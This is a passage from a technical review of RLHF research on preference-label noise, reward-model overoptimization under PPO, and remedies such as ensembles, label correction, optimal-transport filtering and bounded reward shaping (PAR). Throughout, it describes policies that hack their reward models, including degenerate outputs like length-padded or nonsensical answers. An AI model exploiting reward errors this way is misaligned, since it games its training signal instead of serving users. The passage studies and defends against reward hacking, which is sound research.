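With both methods, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and reduced performance only slightly. The ensembles still helped when 35% of the labels were wrong. With 25% wrong, their gold reward stayed close to its best level even when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000.

It is harder to tell how much of the single reward model's trouble came from the flips. In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones, but these percentages mean little because a reward model's score has no natural zero. Win rates avoid this problem. PPO policies trained with the disagreement penalty beat those trained with single reward models 60.2% of the time with clean labels and 63.0% with flipped labels, and both figures varied by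 more than 3 points depending on which single model they were compared with. By this measure, the ensemble helped nearly as much with clean labels as with flipped ones.

At the start of PPO, the variance between the five reward models was much higher with flipped labels than with clean ones. The variance then grew about 2.5 times when PPO maximised the models' plain average, but only about 20% with the disagreement penalty. All five models had seen the same flipped labels, so label noise evidently increased the variation between seeds, probably because each model memorised the wrong labels in its own way during five passes over the data. Coste and colleagues did not divide the variance by the typical reward gap, so the comparison is only approximate.

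The failures in these runs were due to overoptimization, and the text sometimes came close to collapse. For example, when asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a PPO policy trained with a single reward model repeatedly called it "a major hub". However, results varied so little between PPO seeds that the researchers used only one seed for most comparisons.

### Whether the noise was necessary

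Coste and colleagues also reproduced Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves. They deliberately used the flipped labels because they had found overoptimization hard to observe with clean labels at 12,500 samples per prompt, the most they could manage. They add that AlpacaFarm's own experiments with label noise agree with this finding.

Label noise therefore speeds up overoptimization but isn't required for it. Gao and colleagues observed it with perfectly consistent labels, using best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 samples per prompt. Some of the reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels also led to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. The one with the worst validation loss did not, so validation loss would have been a poor warning.

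### Accuracy holds while the scores shrink

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that a reward model often loses little accuracy when a quarter of its labels are wrong. They flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that accuracy stayed largely the same until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, 13 of their 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy.

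These percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives 50%. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of that leaves 63%, so the model loses about a third of its margin over chance. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogues, which kept 78.9% of its best accuracy and would fall from 70% to about 55% in the same example.

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random flips of fewer than half the labels shrink the average gap between the two scores without reversing it. Shen, Sharma and Qin saw the gap shrink as they flipped more labels, with the probabilities their models gave to the preferred response moving toward 0.5.

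The table shows this for a pair on which 90% of careful labelers agree. The fourth column gives the KL coefficient that would have the same effect on the unshrunken scores as β = 0.05 has on the shrunken ones when PPO runs. The last column uses the rule of thumb that, for finding the better of two close responses, a noisy label is worth about (1 − 2ε)² as much as a clean one, where ε is the flip rate.

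| Labels flipped | Probability for the better response | Reward gap | Equivalent β on clean scores | Clean labels worth as much as 1,000 noisy ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.07 | 640 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.11 | 360 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 160 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 40 |

The last column suggests why accuracy falls slowly at first and then quickly. Flipping 30% of the labels is like cutting the dataset to a sixth of its size, or halving it 2.6 times. In OpenAI's summarization data, each doubling of the dataset added about 1.1 points of accuracy, so flipping 30% of the labels would lower accuracy by about 3 points, and flipping 40% by about 5. Accuracy should fall more on datasets where reward models gain more from extra data. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, each doubling added between 2.4 and 4.7 points, so flipping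 30% should lower accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Shen, Sharma and Qin's models lost between 6% and 15% of their best accuracy there.

Labels that were wrong before the flipping add to the noise. Shen, Sharma and Qin suspect that Anthropic's dialogues contain more noise than the other datasets. If 25% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random leaves 40% wrong (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3).

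The fourth column matters most for PPO because it predicts a lower KL. In this example, flipping 20% of the labels strengthens the penalty relative to the score about as much as doubling β. In OpenAI's summarization runs, doubling β cut the KL to a fifth. An engineer who saw the lower KL and the slower rise in reward might call the run weak, but probably not unstable.

Smaller scores aren't necessarily worse, either. With clean labels, one of Shen, Sharma and Qin's models was overconfident, and its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 18 percentage points. With 30% of the labels flipped, the average difference was about 9 points. A model that always predicted 0.5 would do even better on this test, so the test doesn't measure whether the reward is useful. But it does show that the larger scores from clean labels overstated how likely the model was to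 be right.

### A noisy reward model with a higher KL

An experiment with PPO contradicts the prediction of a lower KL. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on clean labels and another with 30% of the labels flipped. They ran PPO against each and measured the results with a separate gold reward model. The gold reward kept improving with the clean reward model but declined later in the run with the noisy one, and the policy trained on the noisy one moved further from the reference model. The win rate was 74.3% for the policy trained with the clean reward model and 48.7% for the other.

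The researchers write that the larger KL undermines the stability of reinforcement learning. This is the closest any of the flip experiments comes to the claim that inconsistent labels make PPO diverge. But they describe overoptimization with a higher KL. They don't mention exploding losses or a collapse, and they show one comparison at one noise rate.

Reward scaling may explain part of the conflict. Zhang, Jing and colleagues used PPO-max with a KL coefficient of 0.05 for their main experiments. If they also used it in this comparison, its reward normalisation removed the extra restraint from shrunken scores. That would explain why the KL did not fall, but not why it rose above that of the clean run, which requires errors that reward the policy for moving away from ordinary text. Memorisation is another possible explanation, since their usual recipe trains the reward model for two passes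 over the data. Running both reward models with raw scores, and again with scores set to the same spread, would separate these effects.

Their reward models also tolerated flips less evenly than those of Shen, Sharma and Qin. On Anthropic's dialogues, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.5% with 20% of the labels flipped, and to 60.0% with 40%. With Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 83.9% to 69.4% and 60.6% at the same flip rates. Accuracy fell most with the curated dataset, although Shen, Sharma and Qin had suggested that better datasets can tolerate more noise.

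Zhang, Jing and colleagues address label noise by training two reward models together. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogues flipped, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4%.

### A reward model built from sparse features

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) changed the reward model itself in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Each response activates some of the model's features, and its score is the sum of each activation times that feature's weight, which is the same for all responses. Activations and weights cannot be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. A feature that explains only a handful of odd labels should therefore end up with little or no weight.

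They tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter reward model, with 10% to 40% of 40,000 labels flipped. With 40% flipped, it beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry model by up to 16.7% and came close to an ordinary model trained with only 10% or 20% flipped.

Their main PPO runs do not test this tolerance, because the reward model was trained on the Skywork preference data with no reported flips. PPO with this reward model improved the average scores of two 8-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks. The printed averages show gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but the individual scores in the same table give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two experts who compared the first model's answers from before and after PPO preferred the new ones 51% of the time and the old ones 31%.

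### Noise added to the reward itself

Flipping a label and disturbing a reward are different operations. Suppose that every time PPO scores a response, someone adds a fresh random number z with an average of zero. The expected update stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+z)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Individual updates become less reliable, but larger batches compensate. A trained reward model's errors are fixed, so no batch size averages them out.

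If a program that checks answers errs at random, its errors act much like fresh noise. Suppose the correct reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each reward flips with probability ε. The expected reward is then (1 − 2ε)r + ε. The added ε is a harmless shift, but the factor 1 − 2ε shrinks the difference between right and wrong answers, to a fifth of its size at a flip rate of 40%. Learning slows, but right answers still earn more on average.

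Gao and colleagues analysed a case in between, in which the reward model's score equals the gold reward X plus an independent error Z that belongs to the response. If both follow bell curves and Z averages zero, a response that scores s above average has an expected gold reward of

$$s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

above average. If the error has half the spread of the gold reward, the fraction is 0.8, so a response that looks 2 points better is really 1.6 points better. Selecting on a noisy score wastes some effort, but a higher score always means a higher expected gold reward. Independent noise of this kind therefore cannot produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They attribute the decline mostly to the reward model's failures on text unlike its training data. Noise with more extreme values could also break the rule.

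### The flip experiments side by side

In the table, "RM" stands for reward model. The table omits Ramé and colleagues' test with 25% swapped labels because they used REINFORCE instead of PPO.

| Source | Labels flipped | Models | Algorithm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 0% | RMs of 3M to 3B, main policy 1.2B | PPO and best-of-n | Gold reward rises, then falls |
| Coste and colleagues | 25% | Single 44M RM, policy 1.4B | PPO | Overoptimization unless β is about 0.2 |
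| Coste and colleagues | 25% | Five 44M RMs, policy 1.4B | PPO | No overoptimization at β = 0.01 with the cautious scores |
| Coste and colleagues | 35% | 44M RMs, policy 1.4B | PPO and best-of-n | Ensembles still help |
| Shen, Sharma and Qin | 30% | RMs of 350M to 7B | None | 79% to 95% of best accuracy |
| Zhang, Jing and colleagues | 30% | 3B RM | PPO | Gold reward falls late, KL higher than with clean labels |
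| Duan and colleagues | 10% to 40% | 2B RM | None with flipped labels | Sparse model more accurate than the ordinary one |

### Errors that point the same way

All these experiments flipped labels at random, which is probably the least harmful way to get a quarter of them wrong. In a dataset of 46,000 comparisons with 11,500 wrong labels, where length is unrelated to quality, random errors favour the longer response about as often as the shorter one, and the surplus in either direction is typically around √11,500, or 107 labels. If every error comes from a labeler who prefers longer responses, the surplus is 11,500. The noise rate is the same, but the second dataset contains about a hundred times as much evidence that longer responses are better, a rule PPO can follow on every prompt.

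The gold-reward design also assumes that each pair has one right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's labels can differ from what people actually want, and that their experiments don't capture the overoptimization this causes.

Estimates of noise in real data have the same ambiguity. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the noise in the Reddit summary comparisons at 21% to 27%, according to figures reprinted by Zhang, Jing and colleagues. OpenAI's judges disagreed with one another at similar rates, 23% to 28%, so the estimates may include differences of taste as well as mistakes.

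Zhang, Jing and colleagues also have some evidence on naturally hard-to-judge pairs. They trained one reward model on the half of Anthropic's data whose loss fluctuated most during training, which included many pairs that people find difficult to tell apart. They trained a second on the half with the highest average loss, where labels often contradicted common sense. After PPO on helpfulness prompts, the policy from the fluctuating half lost 47.4% of its comparisons, and the policy from the high-loss half lost 30.0%. On harmlessness prompts, the two lost about equally often, at 18.0% and 20.0%. The hard-to-judge pairs may therefore have done more damage than the apparently mislabeled ones on helpfulness, but the halves overlap and differ in more than their labels, so the cause is uncertain.

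## Correcting suspect labels before running PPO

In a real dataset, unlike one where researchers have flipped labels on purpose, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues used the score gaps from their ten reward models to identify suspect labels in Anthropic's dialogues, corrected them, and compared the PPO runs that followed. Among studies using original human labels, this is the most direct test so far of whether bad labels make PPO unstable, but its PPO runs omitted the usual KL penalty.

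### Ten models vote on each pair

The ten models, all built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, saw the same labels in different orders. For pair i, write $d_{i,m}$ for model m's gap (chosen minus rejected). The average of the ten gaps is the pair's preference strength, and their standard deviation shows how far the models differ:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(d_{i,m}-\hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

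About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average preference strength. In one of them, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the labeler chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of practical advice. This pair's average was −5.86, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and the label looks like a mistake.

Wang and colleagues sorted the training data by preference strength, split it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on validation pairs. Those trained on the next two tenths were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the rest were useful.

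Poor results in the lowest groups don't prove that the labels there are wrong. If every label is right and the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, the ten models learn to prefer length and produce negative gaps on the 20% of pairs in which the shorter answer won. A new model trained only on those pairs learns to prefer short answers and gets 20% of the validation pairs right. Flipping the labels before training raises its accuracy to 80%, even though every flipped label is now wrong. Wang and colleagues also found that flipping improved the models trained on the lowest groups, and took this as confirmation that the labels were noisy.

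GPT-4's judgements are better evidence because they don't come from the ten models. They matched the original label on 16.4% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. If these judgements are correct, flipping the labels of the lowest 500 pairs would cut the share of wrong ones from 84% to 16%, but flipping those near zero would raise it from 46% to 54%. The lowest 500 are only about 3% of the roughly 17,000 validation pairs, and the case for flipping gets weaker as preference strength rises towards zero.

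An overall error rate of a quarter is plausible. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their labelers about 63% of the time, and if both were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would be wrong on about 25% of pairs. But even if the ten models flagged the right number of labels, many of the flagged labels could be correct.

### Flipping, smoothing and margins

The simplest remedy is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in suspect pairs. Label smoothing is gentler. With the smoothing parameter α at 0.1, a wrong label still trains the reward model to score the worse response higher. At α = 0.5, the loss is lowest when both responses get the same reward, and at α = 1, smoothing is the same as swapping the responses.

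An adaptive margin demands a larger gap on pairs with a higher preference strength:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - \hat\mu(x,y)\big)$$

Wang and colleagues print the formula with the margin outside the logarithm, where it would only add a constant to the loss and not affect training. They presumably meant the version above.

The next table shows how strongly each of three pairs pushes the reward model towards the labeler's choice when the model's gap for that pair equals the average gap of the ten models. The largest possible push is 1, and a negative number means a push towards the other response.

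| Pair | Mean gap | Ordinary loss | Label flipped | Margin equal to the mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.997 | −0.003 | 0.5 |
| Running routine | 0.003 | 0.499 | not flipped | 0.5 |
| Singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.0001 | not flipped | 0.5 |

Under the ordinary loss, the suspect label has nearly the largest effect a single label can have. Once flipped, it has almost no effect, because the model already ranks the pair that way. The margin mainly affects the clear pair about the address, which would otherwise have stopped influencing training. That pair's gap can now grow well beyond 9, so margins also change the scale of the reward that PPO receives.

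### PPO without a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues ran PPO for 2,000 iterations against each of five reward models. One used the original labels and the ordinary loss. The other four used flipping, margins, flipping with margins, and smoothing with margins. They removed the KL penalty so that differences between the reward models would show up in the runs.

| Reward model | KL late in training | Perplexity late in training |
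|---|---|---|
| Original labels | Rises rapidly and fluctuates | Fluctuates |
| Margins only | Rises rapidly and fluctuates | Fluctuates |
| Flipping | Rises in a straight line | Fairly steady |
| Flipping and margins | Rises in a straight line | Fairly steady |
| Smoothing and margins | Rises in a straight line | Fairly steady |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text, so garbled output usually raises it. Flipping the suspect labels steadied the runs both with and without margins, while adding margins alone did not, so the improvement probably came from the labels and not from the scale of the scores. The unsteady runs resemble the start of runaway KL divergence. Wang and colleagues don't report exploding losses or a collapse into repetitive text, and they don't mention rerunning the experiments with other random seeds.

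GPT-4 then compared the policies' responses on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. All four remedies clearly improved on the original reward model for harmful prompts, but less so for helpful ones. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a small gain could be due to chance. The policy trained with margins alone improved even though its KL curve was as unsteady as the baseline's, so better responses did not require a smoother run.

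A KL penalty might have hidden the difference between the curves. It could have slowed the baseline policy before its KL rose sharply, but PPO could still have exploited the reward model's errors at a lower KL. The five reward models also had different score ranges, so a single KL coefficient would have restrained some policies more than others. Leaving out the penalty avoids that problem, but it also removes the restraint that noisy labels would provide by shrinking the gaps between scores.

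The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary label noise destabilises PPO when a penalty is in place. Removing the penalty can make the policy collapse into gibberish even when the labels are consistent, as happened in the 2019 sentiment task.

### A different method on the Reddit summaries

Wang and colleagues also ran PPO on OpenAI's summarization data, but to test MetaRM, a method for keeping the reward model useful as the policy's output changes, rather than corrected labels. Each training step first adjusts the reward model's weights so that its scores for several new responses to the same prompt lie further apart. It then computes the ordinary loss on the old labeled pairs with the adjusted weights and uses the gradient of that loss to update the original weights. Because the new responses have no labels, the first adjustment spreads out their scores without any information about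 which response is better.

After one round of PPO, people preferred the new summaries to the supervised model's 54% of the time and the supervised model's 30% of the time. The rest were ties. The new summaries won 77% of comparisons and lost 16% in the fourth round, then won 69% and lost 19% in the fifth. Summaries from the best round beat those from ordinary PPO 54% of the time and lost 27% of the time. These runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and clipped rewards, unlike the label experiments. GPT-4's judgments were similar, although its prompt for comparing summaries included potential harm, an odd criterion for summaries of Reddit posts. It is still unknown whether corrected labels would make PPO more stable on this data.

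### Mistakes or tastes

The uncorrected reward models did better than the corrected ones on validation pairs with their original labels, but the corrected models did better overall when GPT-4 supplied the labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected models had overfitted the noise, but random noise can't explain their advantage on the original labels. As long as random errors affect fewer than half the validation labels, the more accurate model should also match more of the labels. Unless the validation pairs repeat text from the training pairs, the uncorrected models must have learned a regular pattern in people's choices that GPT-4's labels don't reflect.

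That regularity could be a bad habit, such as a preference for confident answers, or it could be a legitimate taste. Suppose 30% of labelers reliably prefer brief answers and the rest prefer detailed ones. Models trained on everyone's labels will favor detail, and the labels from the 30% will look suspect. Before correction, the best-fitting reward gap between a detailed answer and a brief one is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Flipping the minority's labels makes the data unanimous, and the best-fitting gap becomes infinite. PPO then gets a much stronger reward for detail than people's choices justify. Adding more voting models wouldn't help, since they would all learn the same majority preference.

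*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) closely examined Anthropic's dialogues and traced 25% of the unreliable labels to labelers applying different criteria. Another 39% came from pairs in which both responses made harmful suggestions, and 36% from pairs in which both contained misinformation. Flipping the labels in these last two groups doesn't help, because both responses are bad.

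GPT-4 is also unreliable on close pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had it judge each of 512 pairs from the same dataset 12 times. In the fifth of the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% and matched the human labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it was unanimous on more than half and matched 83% of the labels.

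### Removing pairs instead of flipping them

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) independently tested the reward-gap method with eight reward models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a reward model or PPO. They also tried a committee of six publicly available reward models, which flags a pair if more than half contradict its label. The table gives the average score from a gold reward model.

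| Treatment | Anthropic's dialogues | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Lowest gaps, removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Lowest gaps, flipped | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Flagged by outside committee, removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flagged by outside committee, flipped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the committee flagged raised the score by about a third, while flipping their labels halved it. Flipping reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. It also did extra damage here because Yeh and Li first trained the policy to imitate the chosen responses, so each flip trained it to imitate a response that the labeler had rejected. The outside committee did best on all four datasets when the researchers removed the pairs it flagged,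 which somewhat supports taking votes from models that never saw the disputed labels. But the committee members were also among the strongest public reward models, and none of these runs used PPO.

Lin and colleagues did use PPO. They trained one reward model on all the pairs, dropped the pairs whose two responses it scored most similarly, and trained a new reward model on the rest. This keeps the labels that the first model strongly contradicts, which are the ones Wang and colleagues would flip. They used GPT-4 to compare the policies' responses with the chosen responses in the dataset.

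| Policy | Supervised only | All pairs | Random subset | Large gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA, 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral, 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The last two columns show the best result from several subset sizes, which biases the comparison with the single run on all pairs in their favor. Reward scale may also account for part of the gain. The filtered reward models ranked test pairs about as accurately as the others, but the gaps between their scores were larger. If the KL coefficient was the same in every run, the KL penalty was weaker relative to the reward in the runs that used filtered models.

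These gains seem to conflict with the 2020 summarization study, in which dropping the labels that people were unsure of made the reward model less accurate. An unsure labeler is still right more often than not, so dropping those labels discards useful information. A label that ten models strongly contradict is more likely to be wrong than one the labeler was unsure of. The study's Reddit labels were also probably cleaner, with an estimated 17% wrong compared with 25% for Anthropic's dialogues.

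The studies also measured success differently. OpenAI's researchers measured accuracy on human labels, and correction lowered that accuracy in Wang and colleagues' study too. Lin and colleagues saw little change in accuracy but better PPO policies.

### Leaving the worst matches out

A more recent method drops suspect labels during training. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, use optimal transport, a mathematical tool for finding the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. The reward model here learns from single responses, each with its own label such as good or bad. For every batch, the method goes through these steps:

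1. A frozen language model turns each response into a vector $z_i$, so that similar responses lie close together.
2. The reward model predicts a label $\hat r_j$ for each response.
3. Matching the recorded label of response i to the prediction for response j costs
$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$
where ℓ is the prediction loss.
4. A solver finds the cheapest matching that covers only a share κ of the batch.
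5. The reward model trains on the matched labels and ignores the rest.

Suppose five nearly identical answers have four labels of "good" and one of "bad", and the reward model puts the chance of "good" at 90% for each. The loss is 0.11 for matching a "good" label and 2.30 for matching the "bad" one. With κ = 0.8, the solver leaves out the "bad" label. It would do so even if four labelers had skimmed the answers and the fifth had found a real error. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when noise forms a consistent pattern, and their theoretical guarantee covers only the examples the solver keeps.

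They set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise. Cleanlab is an open-source tool that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogues) | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Anthropic's dataset has about 160,000 training pairs, so the 321,600 examples must be single responses, presumably labeled "chosen" or "rejected". Cleanlab may flag a good response that was rejected for a slightly better one, because it looks like a chosen response, even though the labeler made no mistake. The 38.97% is therefore not the share of wrong preference labels.

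This effect alone could produce a figure of that size. Suppose all the pair labels are right, but the average quality of a pair varies three times as much from prompt to prompt as each response differs from its pair's average. If both vary along bell curves, a classifier that judges each response by its quality alone will contradict

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan 3 \approx 40\%$$

of the labels. The three datasets with low estimates all have ratings of individual responses, which don't create this problem.

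Pan and colleagues used three datasets from the top of the table, leaving out Anthropic's dialogues. They turned the ratings into good-or-bad labels and flipped 20% of them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their reward model had a mean squared error of 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training and 0.062 for the best rival method.

They then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with GRPO, using PKU-SafeRLHF, and measured the share of safe responses on three sets of adversarial prompts.

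| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ordinary | 72.7% | 21.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5, optimal transport | 74.5% | 26.8% | 68.4% |
| Llama 2, ordinary | 95.3% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| Llama 2, optimal transport | 96.5% | 82.0% | 79.5% |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The judge, another language model, counted any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%. Pan and colleagues also trained for only 20 steps to prevent overoptimization, so the late rise in KL that Wang and colleagues saw with uncorrected labels would have had little time to develop.

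## Bounding the reward to keep PPO stable

Correcting or dropping labels means training a new reward model. It takes less compute to keep the labels and the reward model as they are and transform each score before passing it to PPO, so that a very high score gives little more reward than a fairly high one.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a transform named Preference As Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the frozen reference model writes M responses, and the reward model scores them along with the policy's response. PPO then receives

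$$r_{\text{PAR}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

With M = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeler prefers the policy's response to the reference response. Subtracting a reference score removes the offset between prompts, as in trlX, and the sigmoid σ keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

If three responses score 1, 3 and 8 above the reference response, PAR turns these centred scores into rewards of 0.73, 0.95 and 0.9997. Going from 1 to 3 adds 0.22 to the reward, but going from 3 to 8 adds only 0.05. At a KL coefficient of 0.005, which Fu and colleagues used in their first experiments, the gain from 3 to 8 would offset an extra KL of about 9, while the same step in raw scores would offset 1,000.

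The transform multiplies small changes in the score by the slope of the sigmoid, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is at most 0.25. In the original units, a coefficient of 0.005 is therefore equivalent to 0.02 at a centred score of 0, 0.11 at 3 and about 15 at 8. PAR thus scales the reward by a factor that shrinks as a response's score moves further from the reference score.

One reason to limit high scores is that they were a poor guide to quality when compared with an outside judge's preferences. Early in training, the judge's preference for the policy's responses closely matched the preference that the reward model predicted. The match weakened once the predicted preference passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a centred score of ln 4, or about 1.4. Fu and colleagues also argue that very large rewards make the value function hard to train, which leads to erratic advantages and overly aggressive policy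 updates.

### PAR against eight alternatives

In their main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B, Google's open 2-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 examples from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. The reward model ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. Besides plain PPO, they tried three changes to the reward model: averaging the weights of five reward models (WARM), removing the part of the score related to length (ODIN), and adding a squared penalty to the reward model's loss (Reg). The other methods transform the reward model's score.

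The table shows results after one pass over the prompts, with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judging the answers. The win rates are length-corrected and measured against the supervised model on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. MT-Bench scores are out of 10. The mean μ, the standard deviation s and the two extremes are running values.

| Method | Reward for PPO | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
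|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | No PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | $r$ | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| WARM | $r$ from averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | $r$ without the length part | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reg | $r$ from the penalized model | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Mean and deviation | $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | $r$ clipped to $\mu \pm s$ | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
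| Minimum and maximum | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, averaged | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

A win rate near zero means the policy had become useless. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the policy from a plain PPO run answered with text that began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". Another response discussed the Caribbean at length but never gave the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user wanted.

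Clipping limits each reward, but it failed here. Its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores and don't stop those scores from climbing. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 on the raw score reduced overoptimization. The weak KL penalty may also explain why clipping and normalisation did so much worse here than in the Chinese chat runs, which used a KL coefficient ten times as large, although the two reward models' scores may differ in scale.

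The row for minimum and maximum most weakens the case for PAR. That method came within four points of PAR even though it only shifts and divides the score, so a given increase in score adds the same reward whether the score is high or low. Much of the benefit in the first pass may therefore have come from making the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores also improved the win rate, but their benchmark comparison has no row for plain PPO with a larger coefficient.

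The second pass gives better evidence for the shape of the curve. When the three best runs continued, the win rates of WARM and the minimum–maximum method fell, while PAR's stayed high.

They also tried other S-shaped curves. One of them, σ(3(z − 3)), lies between 0 and 1 like PAR but has a slope of only 0.0004 at a centred score of 0, where PAR's slope is 0.25. The policy improved slowly at first and overoptimized after reaching the steep part of the curve. Evidently the curve had to start steep and level off gradually, as well as be bounded. One reference response worked about as well as ten.

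### Collapses with the same labels

Fu and colleagues then compared PAR with raw scores on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, using four base models and three reinforcement learning algorithms. One of these, advantage actor-critic (A2C), has a value function like PPO but doesn't clip the policy update. Another, GRPO, has no value function. The table describes the runs with raw scores, in which GPT-5-nano judged the responses.

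| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Overoptimization after about 10,000 steps | Collapse, win rate down to 40% | Stable, slight late decline |
| Gemma2-9B | Collapse, win rate down to 0% | Collapse, win rate down to 0% | Slight late decline |
| Llama3.1-8B | Collapse | Stable | Win rate falls from 68% to 52% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Stable | Stable | Stable, ends at 84% |

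None of the PAR runs collapsed. With Gemma2-2B and A2C, for example, PAR kept a win rate of about 74%.

The reward model's score also fell, so these collapses were training divergence and not just overoptimization. In the A2C run with Gemma2-2B, the score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate declined, and then the score dropped to 1.7.

The raw and PAR runs used the same preference data, so contradictory labels were not enough to cause the collapse. The labels may still have contributed by making the reward model's high scores unreliable, but Fu and colleagues did not vary them to test this.

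All the collapses occurred with algorithms that use a value function, which supports the claim that high rewards destabilize training through the value function. GRPO, which has none, differs in other ways that could also explain why it didn't collapse. It divides by the spread of each group's rewards, which cancels their overall size, and it mostly ran with different learning rates. The value function's loss was lower and steadier under PAR, but shrinking the rewards automatically lowers a squared error. Dividing the error by the spread of the rewards would show whether the predictions had improved.

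A theorem in the paper bounds the variance of the discounted return by 1/(1 − γ)² when every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1. At the paper's setting of γ = 0.999, that bound is a million, which is so loose that it is almost useless for these runs. A simpler argument gives a more useful bound. PAR adds only one number between 0 and 1 to each response, and such a number has a variance of at most 0.25. Both arguments apply to any other reward between 0 and 1.

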